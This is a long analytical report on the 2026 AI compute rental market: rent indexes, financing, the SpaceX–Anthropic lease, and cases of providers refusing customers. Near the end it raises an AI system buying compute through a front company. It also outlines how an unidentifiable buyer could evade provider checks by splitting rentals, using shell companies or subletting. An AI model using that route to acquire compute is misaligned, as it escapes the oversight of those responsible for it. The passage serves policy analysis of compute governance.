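Providers usually keep the price of on-demand rental (hourly rental without a commitment) fixed for long periods, so when demand rises, the machines sell out before the price changes. From February 2026, new customers could not rent any machines at the quoted price because existing customers would not give theirs up.

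In March, the contract price of the H100 was back to its level of two years earlier, but still well below that of early 2023, when the chip was new. Unusually for an ageing chip, the H100 had stopped losing value. SemiAnalysis knew of customers renewing their H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had signed two or three years before.

SemiAnalysis attributed the turn first to demand. AI agents that work through many steps, often several at a time, use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, and the use of image and video generators was also spreading. Supply problems then made the shortage worse. Contract prices for two common types of computer memory were on course to reach four and five times what they had been a year earlier. OpenAI's reported memory orders probably contributed, whether or not the company also wanted to keep memory from its rivals. Server makers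 raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost them, and some cloud operators postponed or dropped new clusters because the expected returns were no longer high enough.

### The autumn peak

Blackwell prices rose faster than those of older chips. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's index for the Blackwell B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, and that its premium over the older H200 widened from $0.28 to $1.80. SemiAnalysis reported that customers of Amazon's cloud were competing that spring to pay $14 for B200s that Amazon could take back at short notice. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85.

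How much prices rose depends on the index. The $9.52 figure is nearly double Ornn's April figure, but Silicon Data found hourly B200 rentals in November only 28% above their May level, according to a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *Nvidia B200 Spot Rental Prices in November Up 28% From Six Months Earlier* (2026). Some of the gap may be due to timing, since prices were rising quickly in April, and some must come from differences in what each firm counts.

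Silicon Data's figures are more useful for comparing contract lengths, since a single firm collected them all. Over the same six months, prices rose 22% for 12-month B200 contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. A customer who signs for two years pays roughly the average rent it expects over that time, so the smaller rise suggests that buyers expected the shortage to ease. In the spring, some had feared it would worsen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, based on Silicon Data's estimates of future prices, that some companies were paying more than the current hourly rate to secure chips for later.

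Rents began to fall at different times for different chips. Ornn's index for the B300 fell 24% from mid-October, and its indexes for the H200 and B200 fell 16% and about 9% from early November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% drop in B300 and GB300 contract prices in November. Wallstreetcn's *Nvidia's Top GPU Prices Fall for the First Time* (2026) reported that this was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. In the last week of November, however, EconoTimes reported that B200 rents were rising again. Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), published on 30 November, still showed rents up over the year on Silicon Data's figures. The November fall followed a very high peak, and even afterwards every index showed Blackwell rents far above early spring levels.

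### Who paid the scarcity premium

The best evidence comes from SpaceX, which merged in February 2026 with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI and rents out many of the chips it acquired. Until late November it asked small renters for $15 to $15.50 per GPU-hour for Blackwell chips. It then cut the price to $10 to $12, which Parekh describes as about what its largest customers, Anthropic and Google, were already paying. For a start-up that runs 1,000 GPUs around the clock, a difference of $4 per GPU-hour is about $2.9 million a month.

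Some of that difference may have been a volume discount, since one large customer with its own engineers is cheaper to serve than fifty small ones. But the supply coming to market had changed by the last week of November, while the cost of serving small customers had not suddenly fallen. SpaceX had good reason to fill its machines quickly, because most of its leases are short and many newer Nvidia chips are due in 2027. Most of the $4 was therefore probably a scarcity premium.

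Large customers also paid a premium, though a smaller one. The price of the H200 was about $2 in early March, judging by Ornn's figures, and Parekh gives a going rate of $6.53 for the same ageing chip at the end of November. Buyers who had signed long contracts in 2025, near the bottom of the market, avoided the increase. SemiAnalysis expected providers whose contracts ran out soonest to gain the most at first, since they could rent the same machines out again at the new price.

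AI users mostly did not pay the premium. Developers bill business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Phillips attributed the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Better software and newer chips also produce more tokens per hour, which covers part of the gap. Investors and lenders covered much of the rest, and the amount they would supply largely determined what each developer could bid.

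### Capacity sold before others could bid

Small renters paid the most per hour and had the hardest time finding chips. According to SemiAnalysis findings reported by Wallstreetcn, the market for rentals of under three years was close to a standstill for most of 2026 because sellers had committed nearly all new capacity to large AI developers and cloud companies in contracts of up to five years. By April, customers had booked everything due to come online until August or September. Developers were also renewing their leases on old H100s and H200s, so those chips did not return to the market either.

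Contract size explains much about who got the chips. At an illustrative $5 per GPU-hour, a 50-megawatt cluster of 24,000 GB300s costs about $5.3 billion over five years. A 20% prepayment is more than $1 billion in cash, and take-or-pay terms oblige the customer to pay the rest whether or not it uses the chips. A start-up that rents 64 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour commits about $1.3 million. Even if it doubled its hourly offer, it would hardly interest a seller choosing between the two customers.

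Sellers like long contracts for their certainty as well as their size. A neocloud with a five-year customer can take out a five-year loan against the contract and need not worry about what a GB300 will rent for in year four. SemiAnalysis put the annual percentage return on such projects in the teens. If the neocloud rents to a start-up that offers more per hour for six months, it has to find another tenant afterwards, perhaps in a worse market. Money mattered a great deal in 2026, but the ability to commit to paying years ahead, and to convince lenders of that commitment, mattered most.

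By October some cloud companies were asking start-ups for similar terms. QbitAI's *The State of AI in Silicon Valley* (2026), a Chinese digest of press reports, described demands for multi-year contracts, prepayments of up to 30% of the contract's value and a third party to guarantee payment. Start-ups risked spending their cash on idle machines if they reserved too much, or turning customers away if they reserved too little.

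When buyers sign long contracts early to reserve capacity for growth they only hope to have, they leave others short. By the end of the year it was clear that some developers had reserved capacity this way.

Small companies found ways around the shortage, mostly by relying on larger organizations. Y Combinator set up a cluster in July for the very young start-ups it invests in, and the investment firm Radical Ventures helped its companies coordinate contracts with suppliers. San Francisco Compute, which finds spare machines and rents them out, came across servers in old chicken houses in the rural United States. Other companies had been reselling rented capacity without owning any chips. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* (2026) reported that some of them had started to buy chips because they could no longer rent enough.

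### Sellers that invest in their customers

Some of a developer's budget may also come from its suppliers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. The following month Nvidia's smaller rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each if OpenAI deployed AMD's chips on schedule and AMD's share price rose far enough. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Nvidia also agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell through 2032, which makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow the money to buy Nvidia chips.

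A small example shows the effect of such an investment when supply is fixed. Suppose a chip maker has 100 chips, and developers A and B each have 600 to spend on them. The price is 12, and each gets 50 chips. If the chip maker then buys 300 worth of A's shares and A spends the money on chips, total spending rises to 1,500 and the price to 15. A gets 60 chips and B gets 40.

The chip maker has invested 300 in A and taken in 300 more from chip sales, so it has the same cash as before and also owns part of A. A has given up some shares and spent 600 of its own money on 60 chips, or 10 each, while B has paid 15 each. The investment works like an unlisted discount for A, and B gets a fifth fewer chips than before even though nobody refused to sell to it. The effect would be smaller if the chip maker could produce more, because part of A's extra money would then buy additional chips instead of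 raising the price.

The richer bidder still wins in this example, since A has 900 to spend and B has 600, but A is richer only because the seller made it so. The chip maker is in much the same position as the administrators who hand out credits in Google's internal market. Someone who looked only at the sale would conclude that money had decided it and miss the chip maker's earlier decision to make A richer.

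A supplier has limited power to pick winners this way. A developer that takes a chip maker's money usually commits itself to that maker's chips, so the money is worth less to it than cash from anyone else. The supplier loses its stake if the developer fails, and it may drive B to a competitor. AMD's deal with OpenAI also suggests that the buyer can have the bargaining power. AMD was giving up shares in itself to win an order, which a seller with more customers than chips doesn't need to do. It was trying to establish itself against Nvidia, and a famous customer would help.

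### Credit and share sales

Most of the rest comes from lenders and shareholders. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries an interest rate of about 7%, because most of the customers behind it have top credit ratings. Investors who buy CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, which fund its next data centers, want 15% to 16%.

That gap changes what a provider must charge. Suppose an accelerator with its share of the server and network costs $50,000, and the provider borrows the full amount and repays it in equal annual instalments over five years. The repayments come to about $1.39 for every hour of the year at 7% interest and about $1.70 at 15%. Two providers with identical chips would therefore have costs that differ by 31 cents an hour before electricity. Because the interest rate depends on the tenant's credit rating, a start-up with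 weak credit faces a higher price for compute even if it pays every bill on time.

SemiAnalysis warned that lenders had come to depend on large clouds to guarantee neoclouds' contracts, and that once those clouds had guaranteed as much as they could, lenders would run out of projects to finance. It thought most banks still did not understand the business well enough to judge a cluster on its own merits.

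Share sales can bring in much more. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than five times what Nvidia and Microsoft had offered to invest a year before, so by then Anthropic largely no longer needed its suppliers' money, though it still needed money from others. According to a headline in The Information (2026), Anthropic had signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, and the share sale would cover less than a sixth of that. The rest has to come from revenue, borrowing or more share sales over the life of the contracts.

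A developer's purchasing power therefore depends on investor confidence, which sometimes changes within days. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the flotation. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI, which was still raising money privately, cut the target for its latest round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had trouble raising even that, according to *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026). Two developers with similar models can have very different budgets because investors have more confidence in one of them.

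### Chips that nobody auctioned

Nvidia, like TSMC, doesn't just sell to whoever offers the most. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts in February 2024 that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no sense in sending them to a customer whose data center wasn't ready. Even buyers who could outbid almost anyone had to ask for a place in the queue. Later in 2024, Larry Ellison, the chairman of the cloud company Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk had begged Huang to take more of their money.

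Large customers nonetheless seem to be near the front of the queue. *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a blog post by the lender USD.AI, described Nvidia's Blackwell output as committed to the largest cloud companies through mid-2026. This is weak evidence, because USD.AI lends against AI chips and gains if people think they are scarce, but it fits what SemiAnalysis found in the rental market.

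New laboratories got chips partly because Nvidia began to direct some supply to smaller developers in the second half of the year. Wallstreetcn describes a program called AICP, through which Nvidia and partner clouds such as Firmus, SharonAI and GMI are bringing more than 600 megawatts into operation. Most of it is for contracts of one to three years, which smaller developers had been unable to get. Nvidia has a commercial reason to help smaller developers, since Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and selling only to those companies would strengthen its competitors.

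SemiAnalysis found that cloud providers could also insist on larger prepayments and longer contracts, choose start dates that suited them, and take their time choosing the best mix of customers. A well-funded start-up could meet the price and still lose the chips to a company that lenders recognised.

Inside the large companies, executives ration compute, even at Google, which has an internal market for chips and one of the largest budgets in the world. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the design behind today's language models. Less than two years later, Shazeer told a team that Google had cut its compute in favor of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI, according to *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026).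 QbitAI reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes personally moves compute to projects he considers important.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was so short of capacity that it rationed its subscribers by counting use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against their limits, according to Alderson (2026), *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. The monthly fee did not change. Charging more at busy hours would also have reduced demand, but Alderson points out that Google and OpenAI were competing hard for the same customers, and Anthropic presumably preferred annoying some of them a little to losing them.

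### Servers to spare

By December, some developers that had competed for capacity were trying to rent it out. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* (The Information, 2026) reported, citing brokers, that AI start-ups were quietly looking for tenants. According to McKay's account of the article, one was a well-known company that still earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* (The Information, 2026) described a sudden oversupply.

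In April, SemiAnalysis had already heard of renters profiting from the shortage by dividing up their clusters and subletting the parts. The developers who sublet in December were mostly trying to recover money they had promised to spend.

Their excess doesn't prove that they misjudged the market. Suppose a developer rents at $4 per GPU-hour, can sublet at $2, and loses $6 of profit for every GPU-hour its customers want and it cannot supply. Each spare accelerator then costs it $2 an hour. It should keep reserving until the chance of needing the next accelerator falls to 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, which leaves a 75% chance of having machines to spare. If it could not sublet, each spare accelerator would cost it the full $4 an hour, and it would stop earlier, when the chance of needing the next accelerator fell to 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%.

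By the same arithmetic, easier resale would encourage developers to reserve even more. *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Jasper Zhang, who runs the compute company Hyperbolic, has proposed a market for unused reservations. The Chicago exchange operator CME had proposed futures contracts on GPU rents, each covering 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. Zhang pointed out that a company can insure itself against rising rents and still be stuck paying for machines it no longer needs. The futures would also pay out in cash, which is little help to a laboratory if every provider is sold out.

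A more striking sign of slack was Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s at SpaceX. SpaceX offered the chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5, roughly 23% below the going rate. Anthropic may have been replacing old chips with better ones, since it kept renting newer chips from SpaceX. But six months earlier developers had been renewing all their leases, and the return of so many chips to the market at a discount is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

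More supply is coming. The bank JPMorgan, in an estimate Parekh quotes, expects shipments of new AI chips to rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. SpaceX plans 3 gigawatts of data centers and intends to offer capacity on shorter terms, and about 300 megawatts that foreign customers were renting now need new tenants because of new American export rules. SemiAnalysis thinks the 10% fall in November was a correction rather than a sign of weak demand. In its view, the shorter-term market had so little trade for most of the year that its prices meant little, and they settled at a more realistic level once there was capacity to sell. Phillips is more doubtful about demand, because companies' spending on AI has slowed sharply. The heaviest users have slowed the most, since cheaper models now do much of their work.

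Musk responded on the social network X to SemiAnalysis' figures, arguing that there are now two markets. He wrote that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast, high-quality networks and had fallen only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with modest networking. He added that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok model for users, so that its Colossus 2 data center could focus on training, and that it would consider only machines already powered on.

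This is probably partly right. A buyer that wants to train a large model cannot replace one 50,000-GPU cluster with fifty small ones, and SpaceX's price cut in November applied to small clusters. But SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk gains if customers believe that their prices are rising, and the account in Wallstreetcn includes no prices. Some evidence points the other way. The H200 cluster that Anthropic gave up was ten times the size of Musk's dividing line, and SpaceX was offering it below the going rate. SemiAnalysis also found that buyers could now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

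Delivery date may matter as much as size. Musk wanted machines that were already running, which almost nobody had to spare, while the buyers who could bargain were willing to wait until February.

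## Will a cloud provider sell to anyone who pays?

If a provider with spare machines turns a customer away, it loses the rent and the customer buys compute from a competitor. On this argument, competition forces providers to sell to anyone who can pay, whatever they think of the buyer. The argument fits the buyers' market of 2025, when there were roughly 300 providers and prices were falling.

The argument depends mostly on the number of sellers. If each of *N* providers independently refuses a certain customer with probability *r*, the chance that all of them refuse is *r*ᴺ. If *r* is 90%, that chance is practically zero with 300 providers, but 35% with ten and 73% with three.

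The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Many independent sellers. Someone who wants eight GPUs has hundreds of possible suppliers, but very few companies can supply 50,000 accelerators on one fast network.
- Spare capacity. A full provider loses little by refusing one customer, because it can rent the same machines to another.
- No shared rules. If one law, one lender's conditions or one public scandal moves all providers together, their decisions are no longer independent, and the chance that all refuse is close to *r* however many there are.
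- No cost to reputation. Serving an unpopular customer may lose a provider other customers, employees or investors, and these losses can exceed the rent.

Customers also need to be able to switch providers easily. A customer with a lot of stored data, or with software written for one provider's systems, may be offline for weeks even if another provider will accept its business.

### A shortage makes refusal cheap

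Suppose a customer offers $5 per GPU-hour and the machine costs $1 an hour to run. If the machine would otherwise stand idle, refusing the customer costs the provider $4 an hour. If another customer is waiting and offers $4.80, refusing costs 20 cents an hour. The provider may want to refuse because it dislikes the customer, competes with them or worries about what they will do with the machines. In this example, a shortage makes refusing twenty times cheaper.

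The customer can still try offering more. If the provider would give up $2 an hour to avoid this customer, it will accept an offer above $6.80. If it had idle machines, it would have accepted the original $5. A customer can therefore overcome a seller's reluctance with money in either market, but in a shortage it has to pay the rent plus enough to make up for that reluctance.

SpaceX made a similar point in June 2026, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked why it had not published its contracts with Anthropic before its stock-market listing. SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company did not depend on the contracts, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" during the shortage. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of both companies' filings, quotes the letter. SpaceX had a legal reason to play down its dependence,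 since a company must publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. But the claim was plausible because providers were sold out at the time.

### SpaceX's lease to a rival

SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic are the best-documented case of a provider selling compute to a direct competitor. SpaceX's Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude models, and in February 2026 Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, called Anthropic "misanthropic" and "evil". On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool and ended peak-hour rationing for its subscribers.

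Musk attributed his change of heart to vetting. According to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he wrote on X that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and that "no one set off my evil detector". After that he was willing to lease Colossus 1, because SpaceX had already moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, reported that Musk also said SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", but it was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause.

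The commercial reasons for the lease were strong enough to explain it without the vetting. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. Grok had too few users to fill Colossus 1, and Anthropic had more users than its machines could serve. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled with mismatched chips and with delays in linking Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* adds two motives. SpaceX was about to go public and could show investors a famous tenant instead of idle chips, and Musk was suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor.

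SpaceX could also have kept the machines idle for their foreclosure value, to hold Anthropic back, but renting them out made more financial sense. The rent came to $15 billion a year, while SpaceX would have lost less than $1 billion a year even if Anthropic's new capacity had eliminated all of Grok's revenue. Refusing would not have stopped Anthropic from buying elsewhere, either. This calculation leaves out what Grok might have become with the extra machines. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Ji quotes, thought the deal undermined the idea that Grok would stay among the leading models, since no developer that wants to stay there gives up compute.

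### A three-year contract or a six-month lease?

SpaceX disclosed in its first public filing, on 20 May, that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quoted the passage, and Bloomberg put the total in its headline, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

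About a week later, Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* quoted Musk describing a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. The filing had not mentioned a six-month lease. Musk wrote that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, but said that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight".

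The two accounts conflict less than they seem. SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice period. Read literally, his version would have protected the lease until about the end of January 2027. The lease would run until May 2029 if nobody cancelled, but could end as early as the start of November 2026. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* valued it at about $45 billion over the full term and at most $7.5 billion over six months.

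The prospectus also shows that the fee covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, not just Colossus 1. That works out to roughly $5.27 per GPU-hour, more than double the H100's one-year contract price in April, although the mix included newer chips.

Unlike a neocloud that borrows against its contracts, SpaceX did not need a customer to finance Colossus 1, which it had already built. It could therefore ask for a short term and keep the option of taking the machines back. Anthropic agreed to rent from a competitor that could end the contract with notice, which suggests it badly needed the capacity.

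### What became of the deal

The lease had grown by late September, when documents seen by Reuters put its ceiling at $84.5 billion, according to IT Home's Chinese report *Anthropic and SpaceX Sign Compute Agreement Worth up to $84.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic's own filing of 26 October gave a ceiling of $120.5 billion and a later date for the earliest exit.

| Date in 2026 | Who described the terms | Monthly fee at full capacity | Total over the full term | Earliest possible end |
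|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | SpaceX's first filing | $1.25 billion | nearly $45 billion | 90 days after notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | $43.75–46.25 billion | early November 2026 |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing | about $3.1 billion | up to $120.5 billion | early April and end of May 2027, under two agreements |

IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that $120.5 billion is a ceiling, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions. Even so, SpaceX earned about $5 billion in the third quarter, 34.5% of its revenue, from one customer, which it did not name but Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

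In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel and offer a new contract at two to three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to sign. IT Home's *Musk Responds on the SpaceX and Anthropic Compute Agreement* (2026) reports Musk's reply that the clause works both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

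Both were right about how the clause works. Once the fixed period ends, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so the price can follow the market a few months behind. At triple the rent, Anthropic would owe about $112 billion a year, well over the $81 billion that it raised in its share sale. Its other suppliers could not quickly replace SpaceX's capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side could end the SpaceX agreements before the capacity meant to replace them arrived. The SpaceX rent, at about $37 billion a year, exceeds the $29.2 billion of firm long-term commitments that Anthropic's filing lists for 2027, a figure that excludes leases that had yet to begin.

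But SpaceX would also take a risk by giving notice to a customer that supplies a third of its revenue. In June it was confident that it could easily find other tenants, but that looked less certain by late November, when it was cutting prices for small renters and looking for someone to take the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic had given up.

The two companies' public remarks conflict. Eastmoney's *Anthropic and SpaceX Compute Deal Reportedly Unlikely to Last* (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives had told analysts the contracts would not run beyond the second quarter of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Days later, according to *Musk* (2026) on the Serbian site Naslovi.net, he said Anthropic would most likely ask for another 10 gigawatts. That is about as much as he hoped to add in all of 2027, according to figures in Ifeng's *Musk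 Responds to Report That Anthropic May Not Renew* (2026). Musk benefits if investors believe demand is strong, while Anthropic has more bargaining power if SpaceX believes Anthropic can leave. As of early December neither company had given notice, and under the October terms neither could do so before January.

### Rivals sell to each other all the time

Like SpaceX, the large providers commonly supply competitors. Besides the Microsoft deal, Anthropic's announcement in May listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon and 5 gigawatts with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell AI products that compete with Claude. By October, the commitments in Anthropic's draft filing had reached $111 billion to Google Cloud and $110 billion to Amazon, according to Parekh.

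Google also buys from a rival. In June it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or roughly $11.46 per GPU-hour if the whole fee is for the GPUs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google owed nothing unless SpaceX delivered the GPUs by the end of September, and until then Google could withdraw or take fewer. In late November Musk said that Google wanted more (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026)).

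Smaller developers can buy computing power too. Reflection AI, a start-up, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029, about $6.3 billion in all. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, observed that Nvidia had both invested in Reflection and sold SpaceX its chips. Some of the start-up's money therefore came from SpaceX's own supplier.

These companies would find it hard to keep shutting out a rival by refusing to sell to it. Anthropic buys from at least four large suppliers that compete with it, and none could shut it out alone. A supplier that refused would lose billions in rental revenue while most of the benefit went to the others, so each would rather let another take the loss. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, so they profit from its growth even when it takes customers from them.

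Renting out compute now brings in enough money to change providers' own priorities. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), SpaceX earned more than half its money in late 2026 from renting compute to those two companies, while Musk set aside some of SpaceX's own AI projects. Musk warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, because rivals would pay for any idle chip.

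### Customers that providers turned away

Providers have refused paying customers, usually because of what the customers did with the service. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, saying the site had broken Amazon's terms by publishing material it had no rights to. Staff of US senator Joe Lieberman had asked Amazon about the site shortly before, but Amazon denied acting under government pressure. WikiLeaks was soon back online with European hosts.

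Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, in January 2021, days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Amazon said it had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and that Parler had no reliable way of removing such material. Parler went offline and sued, arguing among other things that Amazon was favoring Twitter, a competing network. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler returned about five weeks after going offline, on servers from SkySilk, a small Californian company.

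Competition gave Parler another seller, but slowly. Apple and Google had removed the app from their stores within days of each other, and Parler's chief executive complained that other suppliers had dropped it too. These companies were all reacting to the same public outrage, so their refusals were not independent.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, because its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had investigated after the Guardian, working with two Israeli news organisations, reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft kept other Israeli government contracts, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian also reported, citing intelligence sources, that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's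 data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

Reputation mattered in all three cases, and Microsoft was also facing protests from its own employees. Each provider could afford to act on these concerns because the customer accounted for no more than a tiny share of its sales. Musk's threat to reclaim Anthropic's compute would be much more expensive to carry out. The customers in the three cases also needed storage and ordinary servers, which many companies sell. An AI developer that lost 50,000 linked accelerators during a shortage would have far fewer alternative suppliers, and five weeks without them could ruin a training run or drive away its users.

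### Credit, contract length and identity

Most customers who fail to get compute fall short of ordinary commercial terms rather than being refused on principle. A provider's lenders may want to see a credit rating, a guarantor or a multi-year contract. A start-up with no credit history can make up for most of these by paying for the whole contract in advance, which leaves the lender little risk. But few start-ups have that much money, and those that do would be tying up capital they need for staff.

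Identity checks are harder to replace with money. The law forbids providers to serve some customers, but otherwise they largely decide for themselves how much to ask about a customer's identity. Someone who rents a few machines by the hour typically gives an email address, a phone number and a payment card. These checks are mainly meant to stop fraud, since thieves use stolen cards to rent machines and mine cryptocurrency on them. For a large cluster, a registered company has to sign the contract, and the provider's lawyers and lenders look into who is behind it, so the credit check is in effect an identity check too.

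Even a careful check covers only the company that signs the contract. Some AI start-ups were quietly subletting servers by December 2026, and a provider that has checked its customer may know nothing about the subtenant. A shell company with a respectable director and enough cash could also pass the check, unless the provider traces its owners.

Providers have less incentive to check customers when demand is weak, because they can't easily replace the ones they refuse. A provider with empty machines and loan payments due may ask fewer questions. Voluntary checks are therefore likely to be weakest when compute is cheapest, which is also when a customer with something to hide can afford the most of it.

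### Should providers have to treat customers equally?

A provider that wants to hold a rival back can also take its money and give it worse service. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) considers companies that sell inference (running a trained model for users) and also sell products that compete with their customers' products. Such a company could answer a rival's requests more slowly, reject more of them at busy times or withhold new features, all without changing its posted price. Outsiders could hardly tell sabotage from an overloaded system. Keeping rivals in business but weak may even be more profitable than shutting them out.

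Besanson and Celani propose neutrality duties for companies that many others depend on, that control a service their own products also use, and that are able to discriminate. These companies would have to give outside customers the same quality of service as their own products, offer similar buyers similar terms, and keep records showing whether commercial ties influenced which tools their models choose. An auditor would send comparable requests over time and flag any gap of more than about 15% in the slowest response times, or in the share of requests refused, that lasted a week without a documented reason.

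The proposal covers inference, which differs from leasing a whole data center. Anthropic runs its own software on the machines it rents from SpaceX, so SpaceX cannot put Anthropic's requests at the back of a queue. But SpaceX still controls power, repairs and the delivery of new machines. Musk felt the need to promise in July that he would not sabotage Anthropic (Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026)). A contract with penalties for interruptions would protect a tenant this size better than a promise, and perhaps better than a regulator.

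Such duties are legally easier to impose in Europe than in the United States. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already imposes fairness duties on the largest platforms. In a 2004 case involving the phone company Verizon, the US Supreme Court limited the use of competition law to make companies deal with their rivals.

A neutrality duty would do little for a start-up with poor credit, because it covers only similar buyers and a weak balance sheet is a real difference. It could also conflict with safety if regulators drew it too broadly. A provider that had to serve every paying customer could not refuse one it suspected of being a criminal group or an AI system buying compute through a front company. Besanson and Celani allow for objective differences in risk between customers, which leaves room for such refusals, but the provider would have to show that the risk was real and not a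 pretext for hurting a competitor.

### Who gets in on money alone

A large, lawful company with good credit can buy from almost anyone, including its competitors, though it may have to accept a short notice period or a high price. Personal hostility from SpaceX's chief executive kept Anthropic from buying there for no more than three months. SpaceX agreed to sell partly because it had spare machines and a share sale coming up.

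A small customer with a payment card can usually rent a few accelerators without anyone asking why, as long as some are available. If a provider expels a customer this small for its conduct, the customer can probably find another provider after some delay.

Money is least likely to be enough for a buyer that wants thousands of linked accelerators and cannot explain who it is. Few companies sell clusters of that size, their lenders want to know who the customers are, and during a shortage they have better-known customers waiting. Such a buyer would do better renting small lots from several providers, which suits work that can run in separate pieces, such as serving copies of an existing model. Training a large model requires the machines to work together, so the buyer would need a front company that could survive scrutiny or a legitimate customer willing to sublet.

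## Does money buy electricity as readily as chips?

An accelerator earns nothing without power, which is one of the cheapest things it needs. A developer that can afford the chips can afford almost any electricity price, but may still wait years for a grid connection.

### What power is worth to an AI buyer

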